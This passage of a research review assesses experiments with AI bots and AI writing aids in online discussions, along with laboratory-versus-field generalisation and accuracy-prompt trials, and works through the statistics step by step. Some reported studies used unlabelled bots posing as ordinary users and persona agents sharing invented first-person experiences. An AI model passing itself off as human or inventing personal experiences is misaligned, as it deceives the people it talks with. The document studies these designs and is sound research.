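Statisticians measure this kind of resemblance with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the total variation in a score that comes from differences between threads rather than between people in the same thread. The ICC is 0 when people in the same thread are no more alike than people in different threads, and 1 when everyone in a thread has the same score.

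The effect on an experiment's precision follows from a short calculation. Suppose a thread has m people, each person's score has variance σ², and the correlation between any two people's scores is the ICC. The variance of the thread's total is then mσ² from the individuals plus m(m − 1) × ICC × σ² from the pairs. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the thread's average:

(σ² ÷ m) × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC]

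If the people were independent, the variance would be σ² ÷ m. The part in square brackets, called the design effect, is therefore the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. Dividing the number of participants by the design effect gives the number of independent people who would provide the same amount of information.

Chakraborty and colleagues had 221 students in nine threads, or 24.6 per thread. With an assumed ICC of 0.05, the calculation is:

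1 + (24.6 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.18

221 ÷ 2.18 ≈ 101

So even a slight resemblance between threadmates costs the experiment more than half of its information. The result depends heavily on the ICC:

| Assumed ICC | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 221 |
| 0.01 | 1.24 | 179 |
| 0.05 | 2.18 | 101 |
| 0.10 | 3.36 | 66 |
| 0.20 | 5.71 | 39 |

If the ICC is 0.05, chance is still an unlikely explanation for the fall in unanswered posts after this correction. Each condition then has the equivalent of about 34 independent people. The gap of 36 percentage points between threads without AI and those with generic agents is more than three times its standard error (its typical chance variation), which is about 11 points. Smaller differences, such as 0.35 against 0.48 replies to other students, are much less certain.

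The correction doesn't account for having only three threads in each condition. One unusual thread makes up a third of its condition's data, and three threads aren't enough to tell how unusual it is. A cautious analyst would compare whole threads and calculate how often chance alone would separate the conditions as clearly as the experiment did. There are 20 ways to divide six threads between two conditions of three. Even if all three threads with generic agents did better than all three without AI, that would be one of the 20 arrangements, and the opposite result would be another. The p-value therefore can't be lower than 2 in 20, or 0.10, however large the difference is. Combining the generic and persona threads lowers this minimum, because there are 84 ways to pick three threads out of nine.

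The best remedy is to use more, smaller groups. With the same ICC of 0.05, 221 people in groups of five would provide as much information as 184 independent people. But a chat of a few minutes among five strangers is not much like a thread that grows over four days.

Donkers and Ziegler had each person take part alone, so participants could not influence each other. But everyone in a condition read posts by the same thirty accounts, so the experiment tested only three hostile groups of accounts and three mild ones. If one hostile group included an especially obnoxious account, about twenty people saw its posts.

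### Do people raise more ideas?

Chakraborty and colleagues claim that AI agents broadened what the students themselves wrote about. They used a program that turns each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then averaged the similarity between every pair among the first fifteen human posts in a thread, on a scale where 1 is the highest possible similarity. The average was 0.40 without AI, 0.30 with generic agents and 0.31 with persona agents. Real Reddit threads on a variety of subjects averaged 0.225.

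Students in the threads without AI wrote a lot about football and Friendsgiving, a Thanksgiving meal with friends. In the threads with AI agents, students also wrote about games, films and other holidays, possibly because the agents asked about details. A student who explains what the family ate after the dog got the turkey has written something unlike anyone else's post, but hasn't necessarily considered a new point of view.

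The measure describes a whole thread, so each of the three averages is based on three numbers. It also leaves out most of what the students wrote, since each thread had about 49 human comments. Chakraborty and colleagues report no significance test for the difference. On its own, this result would be little more than promising.

Experiments with hundreds of small groups provide stronger evidence. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) put people from the United Kingdom into groups of four or five to discuss for ten minutes whether AI should be used in healthcare. The researchers had surveyed 66 experts and compiled a list of about forty arguments. Control groups had no bot. In the other groups, a language model compared the conversation with the list after two, five and eight minutes, picked an argument that nobody had mentioned,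 and posted it in the form "Have you considered...?" with a one-sentence explanation.

The first experiment had 1,786 participants and the second 2,611. The researchers randomly assigned which groups got the bot. The main outcome was the number of different arguments each person mentioned, and the researchers removed the bot's own messages before counting. In both experiments, people in groups with the bot mentioned more arguments, with standardised effects of 0.24 and 0.11. Control groups averaged 14.7 different arguments per group in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second. Groups with the bot averaged 16.2 in the first and between 16.2 and 17.4 in the second, depending on how the researchers presented the bot.

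A group therefore gained between 0.8 and 2 arguments from a bot that supplied three. The whole gain could have come from people taking up the bot's suggestions. Some exchanges went beyond those suggestions, though. In one group, the bot pointed out that AI is good at spotting rare symptoms. One person agreed and said it could replace a nurse in detecting problems, and another then asked about mass unemployment among nurses.

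GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, did the counting. Two of the researchers checked 100 comments and agreed with it 80% of the time. Such errors would mostly make the difference between the groups harder to detect, unless the model tended to count merely polite replies to the bot as arguments.

The bot worked best as a moderator. In the first experiment, its effect was 0.33 under the name "Alex (Moderator)" and 0.16 as plain "Alex", posing as an ordinary member of the group. In the second, the moderator's effect was 0.23 and plain Alex had no effect (−0.01). Only the moderator's effect replicated, which matters for research on AI participants because most of them present themselves as ordinary users. It isn't clear that the title made the difference, because the moderator's messages were also highlighted in orange, which may have made people more likely to read them.

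Vuk and colleagues also expected that new arguments would encourage quieter people to speak and that the discussion would seem more representative. But the bot had no measurable effect on how evenly people shared the conversation. In the second experiment, people with the bot thought group members had a less equal chance to contribute, and most versions of the bot made the discussion seem less representative. The first experiment's results for representativeness were in the same direction but weaker. As possible explanations, Vuk and colleagues suggest that ten minutes was already short and that the bot's arguments often didn't fit what people were talking about.

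These experiments also let us check the assumed ICC. Vuk and colleagues repeated their analyses with a model that allows for resemblance within groups, and its estimates imply ICCs between 0 and about 0.06, depending on the outcome. The number of arguments in the second experiment had an ICC of about 0.03. In groups of five, that gives a design effect of only 1.13, so the main results barely change.

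An assumed value of 0.05 for the Thanksgiving threads is therefore reasonable, but it could be too low. People have more time to influence each other in a four-day thread than in a ten-minute chat, and those who arrive late can read everything posted before them.

### When AI helps people write

AI text can also enter a discussion through people's own posts. Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, with 680 Americans on a site modelled on Reddit. People ran all the accounts, so there were no AI participants in the strict sense. But the experiment helps show how AI text affects a conversation, because it measured effects on both writers and readers.

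Groups of five held three ten-minute discussions, about cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Control groups had no AI. Each of the other groups had one of four aids:

- a chat assistant in a sidebar
- a button that offered ideas for starting a conversation
- feedback on a draft comment
- three ready-made replies, which agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral

All four aids made people's comments longer. With the chat assistant, comments averaged 28.6 words, compared with 18.8 in the control groups. People with the assistant or the ready-made replies also became more likely to say that AI suggestions would encourage them to join online discussions. The conversation starters made participation more even within groups, which Vuk and colleagues' bot did not do.

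Only 13% to 16% of comments in the chat groups directly overlapped with the AI assistant's text, so people mostly didn't paste in what it wrote. Many used it to check facts, especially about oats. When people used the ready-made replies, they chose to agree 49% of the time and to disagree 21%. If a platform offered such replies to everyone, discussions could become more agreeable without anyone changing their mind.

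Dislikes rose with every AI aid, and people in the groups with the chat assistant or the conversation starters rated the comments they read as less informative and lower in quality. Møller and colleagues also asked people to rate the replies they had received, and report lower ratings for every aid except the ready-made replies. But in their regression, which adjusts for age, gender, education, employment and politics, only the conversation starters are clearly worse than no AI, by 0.29 points on a five-point scale.

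Møller and colleagues assigned whole groups to conditions but ran their tests as if the members were independent. With groups of five and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, this makes standard errors about 10% too small. The result for the conversation starters would remain statistically significant after a correction of that size, but results close to the 5% threshold might not.

It is harder to tell why readers gave lower ratings. The comments may have been worse, or readers may have marked them down because they suspected AI had helped write them. Everyone in a treated group knew they had the aid, so they had good reason to think the others were using it too. They suspected about 40% of the other members of using AI, compared with 14% in the control groups. To separate these explanations, researchers could show the same comments to readers who had never seen the aids and tell only some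 of them that AI was involved.

Møller and colleagues warn that AI aids can lower the quality of conversation even for people who don't use them. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly, because no group mixed people who had an aid with people who didn't.

### Telling people that an account is AI

Most of these experiments can't show what happens when people learn that a participant is an AI. Donkers and Ziegler told people only afterwards. Chakraborty and colleagues gave everyone the same general warning and labelled none of the agents. Vuk and colleagues' second experiment can, because its bot worked the same way under four names: "Alex", "Alex (Moderator)", "Alex (AI Participant)" and "Alex (AI Moderator)".

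The AI label made no statistically significant difference to the number of arguments people mentioned. The effect was 0.08 standard deviations smaller for the AI moderator than for the unlabelled one, and 0.08 larger for the AI participant than for plain Alex. The AI moderator still did better than no bot, with an effect of 0.15. Vuk and colleagues conclude that transparency rules, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, need not stop a bot like this from being useful.

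That conclusion is sound for the AI moderator, but it doesn't show that the label has no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the label's effect, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, runs from about −0.20 to +0.04, and the unlabelled moderator's effect was 0.23. So the label may have made no difference or removed most of the benefit.

Vuk and colleagues also note that the moderator beat the ordinary participant by 0.24 when neither had an AI label, but did not clearly beat it when both did (a gap of 0.08). The difference between those two gaps is 0.16, with a standard error of about 0.09, so it could be due to chance and does not establish that the label weakens a moderator's authority.

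Vuk and colleagues cite a survey experiment in which people responded less favourably to hypothetical online discussions that involved AI. In their own study, participants met an actual bot, and its label had little visible effect on them. This difference fits the general pattern that imagined choices predict real ones poorly, although the two studies also differed in other ways.

The experiment may have understated the harm a label can do. A bot that asks "Have you considered...?" three times in ten minutes sounds like a bot, so some people in the unlabelled groups had probably guessed what it was. An argument about data privacy is also just as good whoever makes it. A label could do more harm when the value of a message depends on who wrote it. Chakraborty and colleagues' persona agents shared first-person experiences of Thanksgiving, which anyone who knew the agents were programs would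 recognise as invented. None of these experiments labelled an agent like that. The topic may have mattered too, since an AI label could mean something different in a debate about AI than in one about rent control.

### Findings that recur and findings that rest on one experiment

The best-supported finding is that an AI account can broaden what people say. Both of Vuk and colleagues' experiments found this, using large samples, random assignment and a measure that excluded the bot's own words. Chakraborty and colleagues found something similar with a different topic, different agents and a different measure. Their nine threads add little statistical evidence, but the agreement makes it less likely that the result depends on one list of healthcare arguments. The effect is modest, and the bot in Vuk and colleagues' experiments was instructed to supply missing arguments, so an AI participant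 with another purpose might not have the same effect.

AI also often adds to a discussion without raising people's ratings of it. Vuk and colleagues' groups raised more arguments but felt less well represented. Møller and colleagues' participants wrote longer comments but had a lower opinion of the comments they read. Chakraborty and colleagues' students got many more replies, but their ratings were mostly unchanged, except that they felt more heard by the generic agents. A platform that evaluated an AI feature by how much activity it produced could therefore misjudge whether users liked it.

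Conversation starters made participation more equal in Møller and colleagues' experiment, but Vuk and colleagues tested bots that added new arguments and estimated effects very close to zero in both of their experiments. A conversation starter helps someone who can't think of anything to write, while a new argument from a bot gives the talkative members something else to talk about.

Several other findings each come from a single experiment. Only Donkers and Ziegler compared a hostile crowd with a mild one, so the drop in commenting and the lack of a clear change in opinion both need replication. Only Vuk and colleagues varied the AI label. The idea that a fast reply keeps people posting comes only from Chakraborty and colleagues, who didn't randomly assign fast replies. It would be simple to test this properly by having agents answer everyone but randomly delaying half of the replies until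 the person has probably left.

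## How often do laboratory findings hold in the field?

Several reviews have compared laboratory and field results on many topics studied in both settings. The results usually agree on the direction of an effect but often disagree on its size. Social psychology, the branch of psychology closest to research on replica platforms, has one of the weaker records. About a quarter of its laboratory effects went in the opposite direction in the field.

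### How reviewers make the comparison

Reviewers usually start with meta-analyses, which average the results of many earlier studies of one question. Some meta-analyses give separate averages for laboratory and field studies. A reviewer collects as many of these pairs as possible and calculates the correlation between the laboratory and field averages. A correlation of 1 means that the pairs lie exactly on a rising straight line, and a correlation of 0 means that a straight line doesn't help predict one average from the other.

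In *Research in the Psychological Laboratory*, Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999) compared 38 pairs of laboratory and field effect sizes from 21 meta-analyses, on topics such as aggression, leadership and memory. The correlation between the laboratory and field effects was 0.73, and they concluded that psychologists were discovering "truth, not triviality" in the laboratory.

But a correlation ignores size. Suppose three treatments have effects of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in the laboratory and 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 in the field. The laboratory effects differ from their average by −0.2, 0 and 0.2, and the field effects differ from theirs by −0.05, 0 and 0.05. To get the correlation, we multiply each laboratory deviation by its field deviation, add up the products, and divide by the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together:

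(0.01 + 0 + 0.01) ÷ √(0.08 × 0.005) = 0.02 ÷ 0.02 = 1

The correlation is perfect, but every field effect is a quarter of its laboratory size. A platform that adopted the middle treatment expecting a gain of 0.4 would get 0.1.

Something milder than this happens in Anderson and colleagues' own data. At least 22 of their 38 pairs don't involve a treatment at all. They concern differences between people, such as sex, age, personality, or how depressed people explain their misfortunes. By a rough sorting, eleven pairs concern something a researcher could change, and eight of those had a laboratory effect above 0.2. All eight were smaller in the field:

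| Treatment and outcome | Laboratory | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Violent media and aggression | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| Difficult goals and performance | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Expecting an essay test and recall | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Anonymity and aggression | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Specific goals and performance | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Working in a group and slacking off | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Ingratiation and how others rate you | 0.38 | −0.07 |
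| Presence of weapons and aggression | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The average falls from 0.54 to 0.30. Eight pairs chosen after the fact are only suggestive, but Anderson and colleagues give a reason to expect the pattern. Laboratories hold other influences steady, which makes a treatment's effect look larger. They also tend to recruit students, who resemble each other, which makes the effects of personal differences look smaller. The link between a hard-driving "Type A" personality and aggression, for example, was 0.34 in the laboratory and 0.97 in the field. If treatment effects shrink outside the laboratory while the effects of personal differences grow, an average over both kinds of topic will overstate how well treatment findings hold in the field, and replica platforms mostly test treatments.

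### Effects that change direction

Gregory Mitchell, a law professor at the University of Virginia, repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (2012). He found 217 pairs of laboratory and field results in 82 meta-analyses. The overall correlation was 0.64, or 0.71 without one extreme pair from a study of group boundaries.

Laboratory and field effects differed by only 0.01 on average, because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. The differences had a standard deviation of 0.18, and the average effect was 0.17 on Mitchell's scale (a standardised effect of about 0.35). So the gap for a single topic was often as large as a typical effect.

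Laboratory findings held up in the field far better in industrial–organisational psychology, which studies people at work, than in social psychology. The correlations below leave out the extreme pair.

| | Correlation | Effects that changed sign |
|---|---|---|
| All topics | 0.71 | 30 of 215 (14%) |
| Industrial–organisational psychology | 0.89 | 2 of 71 (3%) |
| Social psychology | 0.53 | 21 of 80 (26%) |

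The extreme pair belongs to social psychology, and including it cuts that field's correlation from 0.53 to 0.29. Because one pair out of 81 can change the correlation this much, 0.53 is not a precise estimate. Excluding workplace research also lowers the overall correlation, from 0.71 to 0.55.

Part of the difference between the fields comes from the size of the effects they study. Small laboratory effects changed sign in 23% of cases, medium ones in 6% and large ones in 3%, and about two thirds of the social-psychological effects were small. Some of these reversals are probably noise. If the true field effect is close to zero, chance results in a few field studies can give the average the opposite sign. A change of sign therefore doesn't prove that a treatment is harmful, but a platform that adopted it would still not get the benefit it expected.

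Effect size can't be the whole explanation, because laboratory and field results also matched more closely for small effects in workplace research than for small effects in social psychology (correlations of 0.53 and 0.30). Mitchell suggests that workplace researchers may have had to design more convincing studies because their discipline has traditionally distrusted laboratories. They may also learn from other psychologists' trial and error and choose ideas that have already proved robust. But discipline is a rough guide at best. In leadership research, the correlation was 0.93 for social psychologists' meta-analyses and 0.63 for workplace psychologists', though these were based on only seven and ten pairs of results.

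Mitchell counts a standardised effect below about 0.4 as small. Vuk and colleagues found effects of 0.24 and 0.11 for the bot that added missing arguments to group chats, both well below that cut-off.

A new replica experiment also lacks two advantages that the topics in these reviews had. The reviews include a topic only if enough researchers have studied it in both settings to support a meta-analysis, which excludes ideas dropped after two experiments. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the included topics tend to be successful lines of research. Each number in a pair is also usually an average over many studies, so the quirks of individual experiments tend to cancel out, which can't happen in a single experiment with six AI accounts and one topic.

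### Experiments matched on purpose

In *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, the political scientists Coppock and Green (2015) avoided mixing treatments with personal differences by looking only at experiments. They started with about 80 papers and kept twelve pairs of studies in which researchers had explicitly matched a laboratory experiment with a field experiment. Two of the pairs were about political media, and most of the others came from economics.

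The laboratory and field outcomes were often hard to compare. In one pair of studies, the laboratory outcome was the number of computer mazes people solved and the field outcome was children's running speed in a playground race. In another, the outcomes were contributions of money in the laboratory and kilos of oranges picked in the field. Coppock and Green therefore standardised the effects and asked whether the treatments with larger effects in the laboratory also had larger effects in the field. Across 21 effects, the rank correlation was 0.73.

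This is impressive for experiments with a median of about 40 people in each group, since small samples add noise that usually weakens a correlation. Coppock and Green estimated that an ordinary correlation of 0.64 would rise to 0.80 without this noise. A later *Errata* note corrected those figures to 0.65 and 0.73 and left the rank correlation unchanged.

Coppock and Green used only one of the 17 outcomes from one study, to stop that study from dominating the rest. Using all 17 lowers the rank correlation to 0.56.

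They also warn that researchers may be more likely to report striking comparisons, and use invented data to show how much this could matter. In their example, a researcher runs eight pairs of experiments and the correlation is 0.14. If two of the pairs go unpublished, the correlation among the other six is 0.76. Nobody knows how many matched pairs researchers have left unpublished.

In all twelve pairs, the laboratory and field experiments differed in participants, treatment or outcome as well as in setting. In one pair, the laboratory participants were Canadian students and the field participants were temporary workers in Burkina Faso. Two such experiments can agree by accident if the change of participants raises the effect by about as much as the change of setting lowers it.

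Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013), the study with 17 outcomes, came closest to a clean comparison. It recruited people from one population for parallel laboratory and field experiments on how newspapers affect political knowledge and attitudes. Effect sizes in the two settings were more alike when the delay between the news and the measurement was similar. This makes the high correlation in Coppock and Green's review less reassuring for anyone interested in lasting effects, because all twelve of its laboratory studies and nine of its field studies measured outcomes immediately after the treatment. Replica experiments usually do the same, so they usually don't measure the effects over the following months that a regulator wants to know about.

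### The dispute in economics

Economists have argued about laboratory experiments mainly because of games that are supposed to measure generosity. In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. More than 60% of players typically give something, and the average gift is about 20% of the money. Some economists took results like these as evidence that concern for others matters in many kinds of real markets and workplaces.

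Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, objected that five things besides money affect what people do in such games: moral considerations, scrutiny by others, the context of the decision, who chooses to take part, and the size of the stakes. Their model adds two sources of satisfaction together:

U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

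U is the person's overall satisfaction with an action (a). W is the part that comes from money, which depends on the stakes (v). M is the moral part, which also depends on the social norm against the action (n) and on how closely others are watching (s). A player who keeps all of £10 in front of an experimenter gains little in W and may lose a good deal in M. With more money at stake and nobody watching, keeping it becomes more attractive. The model therefore predicts that laboratory games will make people look more generous than they are elsewhere.

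By the same reasoning, people may be more polite on a replica platform than on X, which would make the replica a poor source for the *level* of politeness on X. But, as with morale in Campbell and Stanley's schools, this would distort a treatment effect only if being watched changes how people respond to the treatment. That could easily happen with a prompt that encourages civility, because people who are already on their best behaviour have little room to improve.

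The experimental economist Colin Camerer defended laboratory experiments in *The Promise and Success of Lab-Field Generalizability in Experimental Economics* (2015). According to Coppock and Green, he reviewed six close comparisons between laboratory and field, along with a larger number of looser ones, and found general agreement. He concluded that no replicated evidence showed economics experiments failing to generalise to the main features of field data. This is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses laboratory results wholesale, but the standard of agreement varied between comparisons. In one, the effects had the same sign in both settings, in another the estimates were similar, and in a third people's behaviour in the two settings was modestly correlated. So few people have looked for failures that the lack of replicated ones does not establish that laboratory findings usually hold in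 the field.

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019), in *On the external validity of social preference games*, tested the games directly. They recruited 363 people in London, who came to the laboratory on three days. On the second day, participants played seven games about sharing, trust and cooperation. On the third, they did an unrelated task and collected their £30 pay in notes and coins. As they left, thinking the experiment was over, they met a research assistant who asked for help carrying two boxes, asked to borrow a phone, or collected money for one of three causes.

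People who were generous in the games were no more helpful than others in the field. In the 2015 working version of the study, only one of 48 correlations between a game decision and a field behaviour was statistically significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. In LSE's summary of the published article, one of 40 correlations was significant, and none were after a correction for the number of tests.

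The test was weaker than it sounds because each person met only one of the five situations, which left between 44 and 73 people in each. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, so the study would usually miss a weak link. Almost nine in ten people agreed to carry the boxes, which left little variation for a game to predict. Strong links would still have shown up. Across the earlier studies pooled in the 2019 article, the average correlation was 0.14, so the games accounted for about 2% of the variation in people's behavior in the field.

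Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez's evidence is about predicting individuals. A game could fail to identify generous people and still correctly show that, say, anonymity makes people less generous on average. Their study does not rule this out, and Coppock and Green's matched experiments give some reason to believe it.

In a follow-up study, *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) tested what would make the games better predictors of field behavior. Students played different versions of the dictator game, and days later a charity collector approached them on campus. Giving in the standard game had a correlation of 0.21 with donations to the collector. Replacing the anonymous stranger with a charity didn't improve the prediction. But the correlation rose by 0.40 when students also had to earn the money first, and it reached 0.65 when a collector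 asked for the money in person.

Some kinds of realism therefore matter much more than others. Making the recipient a charity was the obvious change, since it gave the game the same subject as the field situation, but it made no difference here. Making people work for the money mattered more, presumably because it changed how they felt about giving it away. A replica platform that copies X's layout may be more like the first change than the second.

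The improvement also didn't extend to volunteering. When the students received an email about volunteering a few weeks later, the most realistic game didn't predict who would show an interest (a correlation of 0.03), and neither did donating to the collector (0.02). Even a perfect field experiment on donations would not have predicted which students might volunteer. Similarly, a replica that successfully imitates one platform may not predict behavior on another.

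### Effects that were too large to begin with

When an effect is smaller in the field than in the laboratory, the laboratory result may have been an overestimate, because researchers and journals prefer statistically significant results. The change of setting may therefore not explain the difference.

The clearest evidence comes from trials of nudges. A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented, such as a reminder or a simpler letter, that doesn't forbid anything or noticeably change the financial incentives. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared 26 randomised trials from academic journals with 126 run by two American "nudge units", teams that test such changes for government agencies. The nudges in the journal trials raised the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in the nudge units'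 trials.

The two units gave DellaVigna and Linos the results of every trial they had run, including the disappointing ones. The academic trials were only those that had been published, and DellaVigna and Linos estimate that an academic trial with a significant result was ten times as likely to be published as one without.

Selecting significant results for publication exaggerates effects more when samples are small. The typical academic trial had 484 people in each treatment group and could reliably detect only effects of at least 6.3 points. At that sample size, an estimate has to be above roughly 4.4 points to be significant. If the true effect is 2 points, some trials will still produce estimates above 4.4 by luck, and these are the most likely to be published. Each of these estimates is more than double the true effect, even if the researchers did nothing wrong. The nudge units had about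 10,000 people per group and could reliably detect an effect of 0.8 points.

DellaVigna and Linos estimate that without selective publication, the academic average would have been 3.9 points instead of 8.7. That difference is about two thirds of the gap between 8.7 and 1.4. Most of the rest came from differences in the nudges themselves. For example, academic researchers more often relied on face-to-face contact, which government agencies can seldom use. The split is uncertain because the 3.9 estimate has a standard error of 1.9 points.

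None of this shrinkage came from moving out of a laboratory, since both sets of trials tested nudges on real decisions. If published nudges can lose most of their apparent effect without that move, some of the shrinkage that people attribute to the field probably has the same cause. Researchers can separate this cause from the effect of the field by first repeating the experiment in the laboratory, with a large sample and a commitment to publish whatever happens. For example, the effect of Vuk and colleagues' bot fell by more than half between two experiments in the same kind of online chat. A researcher who had run only the first and then found the smaller effect on Reddit might have attributed the drop to Reddit.

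Academics overestimated how well nudges work in the field. When DellaVigna and Linos asked them to predict the nudge units' average effect, their median answer was 4.0 percentage points. People who ran nudges professionally predicted 1.95, much closer to the actual 1.4.

### What to expect from an untested effect

Suppose a new prompt raises civility by 0.4 standard deviations in a replica experiment, and nobody has tried it on a real platform. A reasonable first guess for the field effect is about half that, 0.2. This is a judgement based on the treatments in Anderson and colleagues' data, whose effects were a little over half as large in the field as in the laboratory. The uncertainty is large. Mitchell's standard deviation of 0.18 corresponds to about 0.36 on this scale. If field effects vary around 0.2 by that much, the prompt has about a 70% chance of improving civility and a 30% chance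 of reducing it. Its effect has about a two-in-three chance of being between −0.16 and 0.56.

These odds are close to social psychology's record, in which 74% of effects had the same direction in the field as in the laboratory. They justify testing the prompt in the field, but not giving it to every user without that test.

A large effect that several teams have reproduced deserves more confidence than a small one from a single study. An effect on what people do weeks later also deserves more confidence than an effect on the opinions they report at the end of the session. *Do effect sizes in psychology laboratory experiments mean anything in reality*, an essay by an experimental psychologist, argues that laboratory effect sizes don't reliably predict real ones. That is nearly right for a single new experiment, but too pessimistic across many topics, since large laboratory effects tended to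 be large in the field too. Mitchell found a correlation of 0.83 between laboratory and field results for these large effects.

### Why AI participants may not fit the record

All these odds apply to a new experiment only if it resembles the old ones. Experiments with AI participants may not, and the difference could raise or lower the chance that their findings hold in the field.

Whether a finding holds on a real platform depends partly on what the AI accounts represent. If a researcher wants to know how people respond to AI bots on X, the replica contains the same kind of account as the platform, and the treatment could carry over almost unchanged. But Donkers and Ziegler's hostile accounts stood for hostile people. To apply their results to X, we have to assume that people behave on the replica as they do on X, and also that they react to the programs as they would to human users. The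 comparisons in Mitchell's review offer no base rate for the second assumption, because the laboratory studies date from before language models could hold a conversation.

The treatment is also less stable than in older research. A psychologist repeating an experiment on difficult goals can set the same goals again. An AI participant writes something different for each person, and a company may update or withdraw the model behind it before anyone runs the field test. People's reactions may change just as quickly, as they get used to AI accounts. A meta-analysis averages over decades of studies on the assumption that they all measured roughly the same thing, and that assumption will be harder to defend for experiments with AI participants.

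A replica platform, however, is much closer to its target than most of the laboratories in these reviews, because people read posts and write replies, as they do on a real site, instead of exchanging tokens. Wang and Navarro-Martinez's results suggest that this similarity could help a great deal if the replica reproduces the features that drive behaviour, but hardly at all otherwise.

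## Do results from replica feeds hold on real social media?

Researchers have tested only a few results from surveys and replica feeds on live platforms. The effects there have mostly been in the same direction but smaller, and how long they last is much less clear. Most of these studies tested ways to reduce the sharing of misinformation, and none included AI participants. That makes them a cleaner test of the replica itself, because the results don't also depend on whether people react to programs as they would to other people.

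### Saying you would share, and sharing

Many studies of misinformation measure sharing by asking people what they would share. Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Self-reported willingness to share political news articles in online surveys*, compared such answers with sharing on Twitter. They took 75 political headlines from two earlier surveys, in which 993 Americans had said whether they would consider sharing them. They then counted the tweets and retweets containing each headline, and excluded seven headlines that had no tweets.

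Among the rest, the headlines that more people said they would share also got more shares on Twitter. The correlation was 0.47 (0.44 in the paper's abstract, which is based on one fewer headline). When the proportion of survey participants willing to share a headline was 17 percentage points higher, the headline got about ten times as many shares on average. The survey answers therefore account for about a fifth of the variation in Twitter shares, measured on a logarithmic scale (0.47 squared is 0.22). Mosleh and colleagues argue that the true link is probably stronger, since bots and the timing of a post also affect the Twitter counts.

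This result supports using surveys to predict which headlines will spread, but it doesn't show who will spread them. Suppose 40 out of 100 survey participants say they would share headline A, 10 say they would share headline B, and A then gets far more shares on Twitter. The survey ranking is correct, but the 40 people who said they would share A may never share anything, and the shares on Twitter may have come from quite different people. Mosleh and colleagues never observed whether participants went on to share the headlines they said they would.

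They also warn that the correlation doesn't show that an intervention which changes survey answers would change behaviour on Twitter. A survey could rank headlines perfectly and still exaggerate the effect of a warning label, because people read the label more carefully in a survey. Their data may show a problem of this kind. False headlines were shared less than true ones in both places, but the correlation between falsehood and sharing was stronger in the survey (−0.54) than on Twitter (−0.34). Perhaps people care more about truth when a researcher is asking, although the noisier Twitter counts would also weaken the correlation.

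### Accuracy prompts

An accuracy prompt reminds people to consider whether something is true before sharing it. The theory is that people often share false stories because they aren't thinking about accuracy, and would recognise many of the stories as false if they were.

In survey experiments, prompts typically reduce people's willingness to share false headlines by 9 to 10%. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a 2025 consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, describes the effect as small and absent from some studies. In an experiment across 16 countries, prompts did not improve people's choices in the countries where belief in misinformation was higher.

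Capraro and Celadin (2022), in *I Think This News Is Accurate*, tested one prompt at two levels of realism. They added the words "I think this news is accurate" to the share button. In the first study, 550 Americans saw 24 headlines one at a time and had to choose whether to share each one. In the second, 558 people scrolled through a feed and could like a headline, share it, do both or ignore it. Capraro and Celadin measured the gap between the percentage of true headlines that people shared and the percentage of false ones. The prompt widened this gap by 24 percentage points in the first study and 16 in the second.

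The effect was in the same direction in the feed but a third smaller. The two estimates differ by 8 points with a standard error of about 5, so the difference could be chance, and a third study, also in a feed, found an effect of 20 points. The feed was still a page of headlines in an online study, and participants' friends did not see what they shared.

The first test on a live platform was a Twitter experiment in Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues' *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (2021). The researchers sent private messages about accuracy to more than 5,000 users who had been sharing low-quality news. The users then shared news from better sources. The result is encouraging, but a platform is unlikely to send millions of personal messages.

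*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) reports two much larger trials that used advertisements. Researchers at Meta ran the first on 33 million American Facebook users. Over three weeks, a randomly chosen half saw accuracy prompts in place of about three ordinary ads. Some prompts were pictures with tips for thinking critically, and others were nine-second videos. The researchers looked at what each person shared in the hour after the first prompt.

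Among people who had shared misinformation in the previous week, the prompt reduced the chance of sharing any in that hour by 2.6% in relative terms. That is about six fewer sharers per 10,000 such users, or possibly per 100,000, because the paper defines its unit in two different ways. The prompt had no detectable effect on the other 93.5% of users, who had shared no misinformation that week, or on anyone's sharing over the full three weeks.

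An academic team ran the second trial on Twitter with a much heavier dose of ads, averaging about three a day for 8 to 22 days. In three experiments, the participants were active users who had recently shared links to low-quality sites, posts about the "deep state", or hashtags from a Canadian anti-vaccination protest. The ads reduced their sharing of such material by 3.7%. Only about 60% of the people assigned to see the ads ever saw one. If the ads had no effect on the rest, they reduced sharing among those who saw them by about 6% (3.7% ÷ 0.6). A more careful version of this calculation gives 6.3%.

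A fourth Twitter experiment had more users than the other three combined, and its users had not shared any low-quality links recently. The ads had no detectable effect on them. When Lin and Pennycook pooled all four experiments, the reduction fell to 0.8% and was no longer statistically significant. It is reasonable to report the fourth separately, since ads can't stop people from sharing links they weren't going to share anyway. But the figures of 2.6% to 6.3% then apply only to a minority of users, whom the platform would have to identify first.

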